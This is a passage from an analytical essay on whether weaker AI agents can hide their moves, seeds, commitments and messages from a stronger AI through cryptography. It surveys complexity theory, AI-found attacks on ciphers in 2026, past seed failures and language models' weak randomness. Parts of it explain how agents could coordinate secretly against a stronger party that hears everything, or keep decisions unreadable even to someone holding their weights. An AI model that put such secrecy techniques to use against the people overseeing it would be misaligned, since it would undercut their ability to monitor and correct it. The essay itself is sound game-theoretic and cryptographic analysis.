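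Ciphers that rely on scrambling rather than mathematical structure have a poor record, though, and both the Vigenère cipher and the Enigma machine were broken. AES has held up better under open attack since its publication in 1998, but that is again evidence only about human attackers. Pimpale's reasons for expecting AI to do well at code-breaking also apply to both symmetric and public-key schemes. A computer can check at once whether an attack has recovered the key, so a model can be trained on clear feedback. Laboratories can also train it on weakened versions of a cipher, in order of difficulty. And few people work in the field. Its main archive received about 2,300 papers in 2025, and perhaps a few hundred people work on any one family of new public-key schemes. The only argument that favours symmetric cryptography is that it has less structure to exploit, and this rests on no one having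 found a pattern so far.

### What opacity needs

Most of what a weaker agent wants to do falls on the muddled side. The agent needs only a one-way function to stretch a seed into unpredictable moves, answer each new situation with a pseudorandom function, commit to a choice in advance, and encrypt a message to an ally who already holds the same key.

Secret communication between strangers needs more than a one-way function. Suppose two weaker agents that have never met want to coordinate against a stronger one that hears everything they send. Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved in 1989 that no construction can give them a shared secret if it uses the one-way function only by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. Nearly all cryptographic constructions work this way.

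An older idea of Ralph Merkle's shows how little security one-way functions provide here. The first agent sends a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and contains a label and a key. The second solves one at random and announces its label, and both then know the key. An eavesdropper has to solve half a million puzzles on average to find the right one, which takes 500 billion steps. That is a large margin against an equally fast opponent, but an opponent a million times faster finishes in less time than the second agent took to solve its one puzzle.

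### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In a 1995 essay, *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds, none of which has been ruled out. He illustrated them with a story about Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. Gauss's teacher told the class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, meaning to keep them busy, and Gauss did it almost instantly. Impagliazzo imagines the teacher seeking revenge by setting a problem that Gauss cannot solve and then showing the class the answer. The teacher's position is like that of a weaker AI facing a much stronger one.

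In Algorithmica, P = NP, so Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher could check. No seed is safe from the stronger agent, which can recover the seed behind some output one bit at a time. It first asks whether any seed beginning with 0 would produce that output. Checking a proposed seed is easy, so when P = NP, answering this question is easy too. The answer gives the first bit, and 128 such questions give a 128-bit seed. The weaker agent can still toss fresh coins and encrypt a message with a shared random key of the same length, but it cannot safely stretch a short seed or make a binding commitment that hides anything.

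Heuristica is a world where P ≠ NP but hard cases are so rare that nobody can find them efficiently. The teacher could find a problem that is hard for Gauss, but the search would take about as long as Gauss needs to solve it. Heuristica therefore has worst-case hardness, where every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, but lacks average-case hardness, where every efficient algorithm fails on typical ones.

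A problem can be easy on typical instances even if no one knows an efficient method that works on all of them. Three-colouring is an example. The problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Suppose a network has 100 points and a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked. On average it contains about 61,000 groups of four points that are all linked to one another, and a single such group makes three colours impossible. An algorithm can therefore solve almost every such network by finding one of these groups and answering "no". In Heuristica, every problem in NP is easy on typical instances, for every efficient way of choosing instances at random. A random seed gives a typical instance, so the weaker agent can hide no more than in Algorithmica.

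The teacher does slightly better in Pessiland, where hard problems are easy to generate but one-way functions don't exist. Nobody there can generate hard problems together with their answers, so the teacher can pose problems that Gauss can't solve but can't show the class the answers. Such problems are useless to the weaker agent, which has to know its own seed to play and be able to open its own commitments.

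In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist. The teacher can choose the answer first and compute the problem from it, as when someone picks two primes and multiplies them. The weaker agent gets pseudorandom play, commitments, shared-key encryption, digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. In Cryptomania, which adds public-key cryptography, the teacher and a favourite pupil can talk aloud in front of Gauss and settle on a problem whose answer they know and he cannot find.

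Pimpale reports a broad consensus that the real world is Minicrypt or Cryptomania. If his fears about public-key encryption prove right, the world is Minicrypt. A lone weaker agent would still have everything it needs for matching pennies, but two weaker agents that have never met could no longer communicate privately. To remove all strategic opacity except what coins and long shared keys provide, the better mathematician must show that the world is Pessiland or worse, and must have algorithms fast enough to use.

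### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica but leave the other four worlds possible. Aaronson therefore calls P ≠ NP necessary but not sufficient for cryptography. Someone would still have to show that some problem in NP is hard on typical instances, which would rule out Heuristica, and then that an efficient procedure can produce hard instances along with their solutions, which would rule out Pessiland.

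For a few problems, mathematicians have managed the first of these steps. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that anyone who can solve random instances of a certain lattice problem can also solve the worst instances of a related one. The random instances are therefore hard if the worst instances of the related problem are. But the related problem is probably not among the hardest in NP, so P ≠ NP would not prove that its worst instances are hard. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed in 2006 that a large class of such reductions cannot start from the hardest problems in NP unless a hierarchy of complexity classes collapses, which most specialists think very unlikely.

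### What AI systems had proved by December 2026

Two results from the autumn of 2026 are evidence about which world is real. The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. In late October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, and its rival Anthropic soon published another.

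The new algorithm is still extremely slow. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), puts its running time at about 2 to the power n log log n / √(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. That exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm tries every setting of the variables unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

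The refutation does rule out one ambitious kind of one-way function, in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits and inversion takes 2ᶜⁿ steps. Inverting such a function is a problem of the 3-SAT type on n variables, so it can no longer require that many steps. Ordinary ciphers mix every key bit into every output bit, and writing one as a 3-SAT problem takes an extra variable for nearly every elementary operation. A 128-bit AES key therefore leads to thousands of variables, and trying all the keys is faster than running the new algorithm. The same difficulty arises elsewhere in NP, and Fortnow notes, for example, that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. One-way functions in general need only resist polynomial-time attack, and the new running time is far above any polynomial.

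The refutation matters more as evidence about expert judgement. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, published a note he had drafted two years earlier about why people believed in the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two other hardness conjectures. The main reason he gave for each was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. All three conjectures were refuted within about a month. Goldreich's appeal to researchers' combined belief in one-way functions rests partly on the same kind of reason.

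The other two conjectures failed by tiny margins. The best running time for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, fell from n² to n¹·⁹⁹⁹². The time for finding all the shortest paths in a network with whole-number distances fell from n³ to n²·⁹⁹⁹⁵. The experts were wrong about exact exponents, but no problem they had thought exponentially hard turned out to be easy in any of the three cases. Longer keys would stop helping only if the experts had made that larger kind of error about cryptography.

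The other major result points the opposite way. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1970s. It compares two formulas for a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids too, the permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. There is a quick way to compute the determinant. The theorem is that there is none for the permanent if a computation may only add and multiply. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound as 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), again up to a constant in the exponent, and OpenAI's as slightly smaller. Anthropic's bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. If the constant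 were 1, it would overtake n¹⁰ once n passed 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

VP ≠ VNP does not imply that one-way functions exist. The theorem concerns the worst case, and it covers only computations restricted to adding and multiplying, which might be much weaker than real programs that can inspect individual bits. As an example of the gap, Fortnow notes that deciding whether even a very simple logical circuit ever outputs "true" is as hard as anything in NP, but deciding whether an algebraic circuit ever gives anything except zero is easy, because trying random numbers is enough.

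It does weaken one premise of the view, that a better mathematician can only undermine hardness. The day after these proofs, OpenAI published a proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4, with matching upper and lower bounds. Aaronson had never expected the lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. The same systems that find surprising algorithms are also proving that other algorithms cannot exist. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96 per cent after VP ≠ VNP was proved.

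P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* that he expected no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A week earlier, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. A proof that P = NP would mean that one-way functions do not exist, but the weaker agent might still be safe, because the algorithm for solving NP problems could be too slow to run. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin (2026) in *AI's assault on the impossible* that almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

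### Longer keys, combined generators and Levin's function

The simplest answer to a better attack is a longer key. Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) describes an attack, found with AI, that roughly halved the bits of security of a proposed signature scheme, and notes that doubling the key size could in theory restore them. How well this works depends on how the attack's running time grows with key length. Suppose the weaker agent wants every attack to take at least 2¹²⁸ steps. If an attack on an n-bit key takes 2ⁿᐟ² steps, a 256-bit key is enough. If it takes 2 to the power √n steps, the key needs 16,384 bits, which is clumsy but possible. If it takes n³ steps, the key needs about seven trillion bits, and the agent would do better to use those bits directly as moves. Longer keys therefore protect against any improvement of the kind seen with 3-SAT, but not against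 an attack that runs in a small polynomial time.

An agent that doubts any single assumption can combine several. Suppose it has three generators, one based on a block cipher, one on a hash function and one on factoring. It draws a separate random seed for each and chooses each move by whether the number of 1s among the three output bits is odd or even. The combined sequence is secure if any one of the three generators is, and the agent doesn't need to know which.

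To prove this, suppose only the hash-based generator is secure, and someone has an efficient test that tells the combined sequence from random bits. Given a string that is either random or from the hash-based generator, they can pick seeds for the other two generators, add those generators' outputs to the string, and run the test on the sum. The sum is random if the string was random, and is a combined sequence if the string came from the generator. The test would therefore break the secure generator, which contradicts the assumption. The seeds have to be separate because two generators that computed the same thing from the same seed would cancel out and leave a string of zeros.

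Three combined generators can supply millions of moves from just three 128-bit seeds. Combining them gives limited protection, however, because the assumptions behind them may fail together. A mathematician who finds a general method for inverting functions breaks all three at once. However many generators are combined, the risk is at least the probability that one-way functions do not exist. Aaronson's 4 per cent for P = NP covers only the part of that probability that comes from Algorithmica.

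Levin showed in the 1980s that an agent can in principle use a single function that is one-way if any one-way function exists. This universal function reads the first part of its input as a computer program and the rest as data. It runs the program on the data for a limited number of steps and outputs the program together with the result. If a one-way function exists, some program computes one within the step limit, with the input padded if necessary to allow more time. A random input has some fixed chance of starting with that program, and when it does, inverting the universal function means inverting the one-way function. Running many independent copies side by side gives a combined function that is almost always hard to invert.

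So if the world is Minicrypt or Cryptomania, this one explicit function can be made one-way, and the weaker agent doesn't need to know which of the ordinary candidates is sound. The universal function also gives one-way functions a kind of support that Gasarch found missing for the three failed conjectures: a single problem whose easy solution would make all the others easy. But nobody can use it, because the agent would need too many copies. If the shortest suitable program is 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of text, only one random input in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ starts with it, and the agent would need roughly that many copies of the function.

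The longer-term reply is to find better assumptions. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Goldwasser argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, quoted in Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), wants considerable resources to go into attacking today's assumptions and finding more robust ones. In July, Green argued in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that AI code-breaking has arrived while the world is already replacing its public-key algorithms, so the timing could hardly be better unless all the hard problems fall or the world is Minicrypt. This reply works for a society whose strongest code-breakers publish what they find, but it helps a weaker agent much less when its opponent keeps its discoveries private.

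### Not knowing whether the assumption has already failed

Only the stronger agent knows whether it has an efficient attack. The same has happened between human organisations. Researchers at IBM knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method for attacking block ciphers, and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Academic cryptographers published the method only around 1990. Pimpale expects similar secrecy if an AI laboratory breaks public-key encryption, and thinks the public might never find out. Aaronson wrote in November 2026 that he was "virtually certain" AI laboratories were holding unpublished results in cryptography, though he was much less sure what they were. One such result appeared on 30 November, a quantum attack on structured lattice problems that *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson 2026) describes as too slow to be practical.

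Rival laboratories seem to make discoveries at nearly the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of each other and proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation followed within a month. Near-simultaneous discovery shortens the time that one strong party is likely to be the only one who knows a result, but the weaker agent learns of it only if somebody publishes.

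In a long game of matching pennies, the weaker agent can also tell from its losses that its moves are being predicted. Over a million rounds of fair play, luck alone typically moves the result by about 1,000 pennies either way. An opponent that could predict every move might win a million pennies, but the weaker agent would notice within a few dozen rounds and start tossing a physical coin. To avoid suspicion, the opponent has to either keep its winnings down to a few thousand pennies or use its predictor only in the one round where the stakes are high.

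Reading a secret leaves no such trace. During the Second World War, British commanders often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to "discover" a convoy they already knew about from decrypted Enigma messages, so that the Germans would blame the aircraft. If an opponent has decrypted a weaker agent's reserve price or battle plan, the weaker agent might notice only a run of slightly bad outcomes.

The weaker agent therefore has to work with a probability. If it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its opponent can predict its generator perfectly, it expects to lose up to a twentieth of a penny per round on average by using the generator, and nothing by using a physical coin. The doubt about one-way functions hardly matters where coins are available, but it does matter for commitments sent over a wire, for moves that have to be generated from a short seed, and for secrets that the agent has already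 encrypted and sent, which it cannot take back if the assumption fails later.

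## The view that a strong predictor goes round the cryptography

On the third view, the stronger agent may predict the weaker one well even if the hardness assumptions are true and the weaker agent uses sound schemes. Cryptography hides keys, seeds and sealed values, but most of what an agent does follows from its motives, habits and circumstances, which an opponent can study without decrypting anything.

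Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, gave the idea its best-known form in his Turing Award lecture of June 2003. The third of his three laws of security was "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated" (Kabay, 2004, *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography*). He added that he knew of no major security failure in which hackers had got in by heavy-duty cryptanalysis, because they usually had much easier methods. He had expressed a similar view in a 1995 lecture, where one of his ten "commandments" was that even bad cryptography is usually the strong part of a system, according to ISRAEL21c.

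Shamir's rule has had at least one exception since. The spying program Flame, which researchers discovered in 2012, carried a forged Microsoft certificate that its makers had produced with a new attack on the hash function MD5. The rule also describes attackers who found the mathematics harder than other routes, and a much better mathematician might find it easier. A stronger AI will still take whichever route is easiest, and breaking the cipher is only one of them.

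### What a sealed decision leaves unchanged

Suppose the weaker agent has decided whether to concede a dispute or fight, and sends its opponent a commitment to that decision. The opponent already thinks a concession is 90 per cent likely, which is odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule updates this belief by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a conceding agent would send this commitment as a fighting agent would. If the commitment is statistically hiding, both would send it equally often, or with a negligible difference. The ratio is then effectively 1, so the opponent still thinks a concession is 90 per cent likely.

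If the commitment is only computationally hiding, an efficient opponent still gains at most a negligible amount from examining the envelope. Let a be the probability that it answers "concede" when the agent has sealed a concession, and b the probability that it gives the same answer when the agent has sealed a fight. Hiding means that a − b is at most some negligible ε. The opponent's chance of being right is 0.9a + 0.1(1 − b). Since b is at least a − ε, this chance is at most 0.1 + 0.8a + 0.1ε, and so at most 0.9 + 0.1ε. The opponent would be right 90 per cent of the time if it ignored the envelope and always answered "concede".

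Hiding a choice therefore stops an opponent from learning more about it, but the opponent can still predict it from past behaviour. If the opponent is 90 per cent sure the agent will concede because it conceded nine of its last ten disputes, sealing the decision won't change that estimate. A player who shows heads in 90 per cent of rounds of matching pennies loses an average of 0.8 of a penny per round to an opponent who has noticed the pattern, however well the player seals each coin.

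Sealing a decision can itself reveal something about it. Suppose agents that intend to fight always seal their decisions, while those that intend to concede do so only half the time. Seeing a sealed decision then halves the opponent's odds of a concession from 9:1 to 4.5:1, which lowers the probability from 90 per cent to about 82 per cent. A long pause before replying or an unusually long message can also leak information. The agent can prevent these leaks by sealing every decision, padding all messages to one length and replying on a fixed schedule. The opponent's estimate then stays at 90 per cent, and the agent can lower it only by changing how it decides.

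### When one move is plainly best

An agent may lose more than it gains by randomising its decisions. In matching pennies it loses nothing, because heads and tails have the same expected payoff against an opponent who also tosses a fair coin. Suppose instead that the agent loses 3 points by conceding and 10 by fighting, whatever the opponent does. The agent should concede every time, and an opponent who knows the two losses can work that out. If the agent fought one dispute in ten, it would lose an extra 0.7 points per dispute on average. Unless a reputation for occasional fighting is worth more than that, the agent has no reason to randomise.

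Chess is an extreme case because both players see the whole board and, in theory, each has a strategy that secures the best result it can force even if the opponent knows the strategy in advance. A strong program beats a weak one by finding better moves, without guessing any secret. A weak player that picked its moves with a perfect random generator would be unpredictable but would lose sooner.

The weaker agent's defenders can answer that predictability does harm only if the opponent would act differently because of the prediction. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so neither gains from knowing the other's move. A best move can also depend on something private. If some agents would lose 10 by fighting and others only 2, each agent's decision follows from its own loss, but an opponent that doesn't know the loss is exactly as unsure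 of the decision as it is of the loss. Encryption can protect a record of that loss, but it can't stop the opponent from inferring the loss from how the agent acted last time.

### The hash of an unreleased title

In November 2026, Anthropic briefed several outsiders on its quantum attack on structured lattices before releasing the paper. One was Charles Hoskinson, described as a cryptocurrency executive in a post by Aaronson that *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes. Hoskinson posted a hash of the paper's title on Twitter so that he could later prove he had known the title. Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono then used the AI models Gemini and Fable to recover it, basically by guessing everything it could plausibly be.

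The title was 16 words long, and finding it did not require reversing the hash function. As with a bare hash of the word "heads" or "tails", anyone could hash a guess and compare the result with the posted value. There are about 2⁶⁰⁰ possible strings of the title's length, 126 letters and spaces. But if a guesser who knows the rumours can reduce the title to ten choices with eight plausible options each, only about a billion candidates remain, which a modern graphics card can hash in seconds. In Bayesian terms, a match is near-conclusive evidence for a title, because the right title always produces the posted value and a wrong one almost never does.

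The AI models provided a good prior, meaning an estimate of which titles were likely. A better predictor needs fewer guesses, so this kind of leak gets worse as opponents get smarter, even if nobody gets better at breaking hash functions.

Hoskinson could have prevented it by hashing the title together with 128 random bits and keeping the bits private until he revealed the title. Each possible title would then have had 2¹²⁸ possible hashes, so someone who guessed the right title could not have confirmed it. Programmers often call such bits a salt, a term from password storage, but websites normally store salts next to the hashed passwords. That stops an attacker from using one prepared list of hashes against every user, but not from guessing one user's password. If Hoskinson had posted the bits next to the hash, DeBono could have added them to every guess. Twenty secret bits would have been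 too few, because they would have raised a billion guesses only to about 10¹⁵, which a few graphics cards could still try.

With 128 secret bits, the models could still have produced a list of plausible titles, perhaps with the right one at the top. But DeBono couldn't have checked the list, and he would have been no more confident than the rumours had already made him.

### Copies of the agent

An AI agent consists of files, and an opponent may get hold of its code, its memory or its weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training). Cryptographic security is meant to hold even if the opponent has a copy of the agent without the seed. But an opponent whose copy includes the seed can predict the agent by running the copy. This takes no more computing power than the agent itself uses, so even a weaker opponent could do it.

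*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) treats a language model's output as a function of the prompt, the random seed and the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. An opponent with the model's weights and all three inputs can compute the reply, apart from small rounding differences between chips. Without the seed, the opponent can compute only the probability of each reply.

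West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested this second kind of opponent. Their program read a model's probabilities for rock, paper and scissors before each round, then played the move that beats the most likely one. Over 500 ten-round games, it won 67 per cent of rounds against Llama-Instruct 70B, a model that Meta had trained to follow instructions, and lost 17 per cent. In a hiding game with seven places, it found the same model 69 per cent of the time. A player that chose uniformly at random would, on average, have broken even at rock-paper-scissors and been found in one round out of seven. The program could have read that player's probabilities just as easily, but access to an agent's weights doesn't reveal the result of a random draw that the agent hasn't made yet.

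An opponent may also read the agent's memory once, say after round 500 of a game. If the generator replaces its stored state after every move by a one-way step, the opponent can't reconstruct earlier moves that it did not see, but it can compute all the later ones. To recover, the agent should mix in fresh physical randomness in one large batch. If it adds a single random bit every ten rounds, the opponent can track both possible states and use the next few moves to tell which is right. The opponent would have to track 2¹²⁸ states if the agent added 128 bits at once.

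### What obfuscation can hide

Another possible defence is program obfuscation, which means scrambling the program so thoroughly that reading a copy of it is useless. The scrambled program must give the same outputs as the original. On the strictest standard, an efficient reader must learn nothing from the code that they couldn't learn by just running the program on inputs of their choice.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak et al., 2001) proved that no general method can meet this standard. The counterexample uses two long secret strings, a and b. One program, C, outputs b when its input is a, and otherwise outputs 0. A second program, D, takes a program as input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the answer is b, and otherwise 0. Someone who can only submit inputs to C and D sees only zeros unless they guess a or b. But anyone with C's code, however scrambled, can feed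 it to D and get a 1, so the code always reveals something that queries do not. The paper then combined the two programs into one, and also showed that, if pseudorandom functions exist, no method can obfuscate all of them.

They suggested a weaker standard called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient reader should be able to tell which one was scrambled. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate method in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built one whose security rests on assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years. A large quantum computer would break one of those assumptions, and the method is far too slow for a program the size of a modern AI model.

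Such a scheme can protect a secret that the program's behaviour doesn't reveal. For example, Sahai and Brent Waters showed how to publish a program that computes a pseudorandom function everywhere except at one chosen input. A reader can run it on any other input and learn nothing about the missing value. An agent could use this to keep one decision secret while letting others inspect how it handles the rest.

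Neither standard protects moves that the program does compute. Obfuscation preserves the program's answers by definition, so the stronger agent can type the next situation into its copy and read the answer without understanding the code. The weaker agent has to leave something out of the copy, either by keeping the seed on a separate chip or by tossing a fresh coin when it moves. Both defences fail if the opponent controls the machine on which the agent runs, because the agent then has nowhere private to keep a seed or toss a coin. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum described one-time programs, which work on a single input and then become useless. These need special hardware, because anyone can copy ordinary software and run the copy again.

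### Seeds that were not random

An opponent can also reconstruct a seed it never saw if the agent chose the seed badly. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, removed some code from its copy of the OpenSSL cryptography library because the code produced warnings in a checking tool. That code had fed unpredictable data into the random number generator. Afterwards the only varying input was the number the system gives each running program, which had at most 32,768 values. By the time Luciano Bello found the mistake in 2008, Debian machines had been producing weak keys for about twenty months. The keys were 2,048 bits long and looked normal, but an attacker could list every possible key of a given type within hours.

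Poker software from the company ASF had a similar fault. ASF had published its shuffling code to show that its games were fair, and in 1999 a team at the security firm Reliable Software Technologies studied it. A pack of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, but ASF's program set its seed from the number of milliseconds since midnight, so it could produce only 86.4 million shuffles in a day. The team cut these to about 200,000 by matching their clock to the server's. A player sees their own two cards and then three shared cards. A wrong shuffle matches all five only about once in 26 million times, so the five cards nearly always left only the correct shuffle. The team's program could then show every opponent's hand and all the cards still to come.

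Both faults were easy to repair. Users installed corrected software and replaced their keys, and an agent today can get a 128-bit seed from its operating system in one line of code. Such faults are harder to notice. Debian's code was public the whole time, and a good generator's output looks random even when its seed has only 15 bits, so the weaker agent cannot check its seed by looking at its own moves. A stronger agent may also be better at finding such mistakes. The weaker agent can partly protect itself by drawing several seeds from unrelated physical sources and combining them so that one good source is enough.

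### Language models asked to choose at random

Language models have a random number generator in their sampling software, but their training determines how much it affects the answer. In February 2026 the security firm Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* reports that the model produced only 30 different passwords, one of them 18 times. Common strength meters rated a typical password at about 100 bits, but an attacker who guessed the most common one would have succeeded 36 per cent of the time. That password still appeared in two of ten attempts at the highest temperature the developer allows.

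Models show similar patterns when they choose numbers. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that 10 of 11 models failed all of its statistical tests when they drew each sample separately, and *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found a bias toward numbers such as 7 and 42. But the bias depends on the task and the language. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models produced nearly fair coin tosses in one language and heavily biased ones in another, but most chose four-digit PINs almost uniformly.

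Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a version of matching pennies in which the matching player's prize for one action, top, can grow. In equilibrium this player should still choose top half the time, because its mix has to make the other player indifferent between its two actions, and the other player's prizes haven't changed. When the prize for top was eight times the base prize, the models chose top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. Human subjects had done so 96 per cent of the time in an earlier experiment. In all 16 replies that Foster read from the model Gemma 4, it calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. *Failure to Mix* (2025) had found the same gap between working out a mixed strategy and carrying it out.

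Showing the models their past choices did not help much. When Foster told them to choose two actions equally often and listed their earlier choices, five of the six switched from one action to the other 80 to 99 per cent of the time. They chose each action about equally often, but an opponent who always predicted a switch would have been right at least four times in five.

The simplest fix is a tool that returns a random number. With one, all six models carried out stated probabilities about as accurately as exact sampling would. Misaki and Akiba found that a model can also do without a tool if it is told to write a random string and compute its choice from it, for example by adding up the character codes and taking the remainder after division by the number of options. This works even if the characters are somewhat biased. If each code is odd 60 per cent of the time, independently of the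 others, the probability that the sum of ten codes is odd differs from one half by about one in 20 million. A model using this method roughly broke even against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs that could see the full history of play, but lost consistently when left to choose freely.

Those programs received only the moves, so the result doesn't extend to an opponent that can read the string as the model writes it. Misaki and Akiba also found that a model can write complicated strings with no randomness in its sampling. An opponent with the same weights and prompts could reproduce such a string exactly, however random it looked.

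The models also had to decide whether to use the random number tool. In Foster's game, Gemma 4 drew a number in 98 per cent of decisions when the prizes were symmetrical, but in only 7 per cent when the prize for top was larger. Against four of the six models, an opponent could still earn about 4 to 14 per cent more than its equilibrium payoff. For the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, Foster could not distinguish the gain from zero. Foster estimated these gains from recorded choices in one-off decisions, so a stronger opponent that adapts during play might do better. Foster recommends giving a model both the tool and the right probabilities when someone knows them. Otherwise the model has to choose the probabilities itself, and an opponent that has learned one copy's bias might be able to exploit it against every other copy.

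## What the attacks found with AI in 2026 show

Aaronson's prediction that AI mathematicians would break some of today's cryptosystems had its first real test in 2026. A somewhat longer key can offset gains from computing power and engineering but may not offset gains from new mathematics, so the implications of each result for the weaker agent depend on which kind of gain produced it.

### Factoring records and old RSA keys

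An RSA user's public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor it can read the user's messages and forge the user's signatures. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had been 829 bits since 2020. It was broken twice in September 2026, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with help from the company's coding agent, Devin. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number (about 270 decimal digits). The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

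These records came from engineering and spare computing power. The best published method for numbers this large, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990. Its running time on a number N is roughly e to the power 1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3). By that formula, which leaves out smaller terms, the 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as the 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit one. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data centres full of graphics chips.

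Increasing the key length from 1,024 bits to 2,048, a common length today, multiplies the attacker's work by about a billion and the honest user's by less than ten. Blum's five-year limit on disputes over the car allowed for this kind of progress by attackers.

In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, with guidance from human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA within weeks, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). One bypasses older protections on digital signatures. The other reduces the work per key for an attacker who factors many such keys in bulk. Both seem to come more from better methods than from more computing power. But NIST stopped allowing 1,024-bit RSA keys for new government signatures after 2013, so careful users had abandoned that key size long before the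 announcement.

### Attacks that grew out of the 3-SAT algorithm

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October was new mathematics, and cryptographers quickly applied it to particular schemes, including the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects much of the web's traffic. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them, and the attacker has to work out how many times someone added a known point to itself. On an ordinary 256-bit curve, the best earlier method for a non-quantum computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. According to a Slovak-language report by kjfriedo, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, Akshima, Kiltz and others in Bochum posted a subexponential algorithm in late October. The exponent in such an algorithm's running time grows more slowly than the key length.

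A similar attack on structured lattices followed on 21 November, in Smart (2026), *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*. The author line reads "ChatGPT (with a lot of prompting from Nigel Paul Smart)". The derivation assumes a theorem from the preprints on 3-SAT and elliptic curves, and it comes with a warning that the underlying solver becomes useful only at astronomical sizes. Szeider calculated that the same is true of OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm. A subexponential attack matters in theory because each extra key bit adds less security as keys grow, but in these cases the effect starts only at key sizes far larger than anyone will use.

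*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) goes back to a conjecture that Stearns and Hunt made in 1990, that no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms beat 2^(n/1000) for large n, and would beat it with any other constant in place of 1,000, but they don't beat 2^(n^0.99), so the conjecture still stands. The paper shows that many theorems built on the refuted hypothesis survive under the 1990 conjecture with slightly smaller exponents. For the problem of finding a tour that visits every point of a flat network once, the refuted hypothesis ruled out any running time whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, and the 1990 conjecture still rules out an exponent of n^0.49.

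The new assumption is only slightly weaker, but it is also unproved and has the same kind of support as the one that failed. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes that researchers need lower bounds that don't depend on any hypothesis. Nobody has yet proved such bounds that are strong enough for a cipher.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

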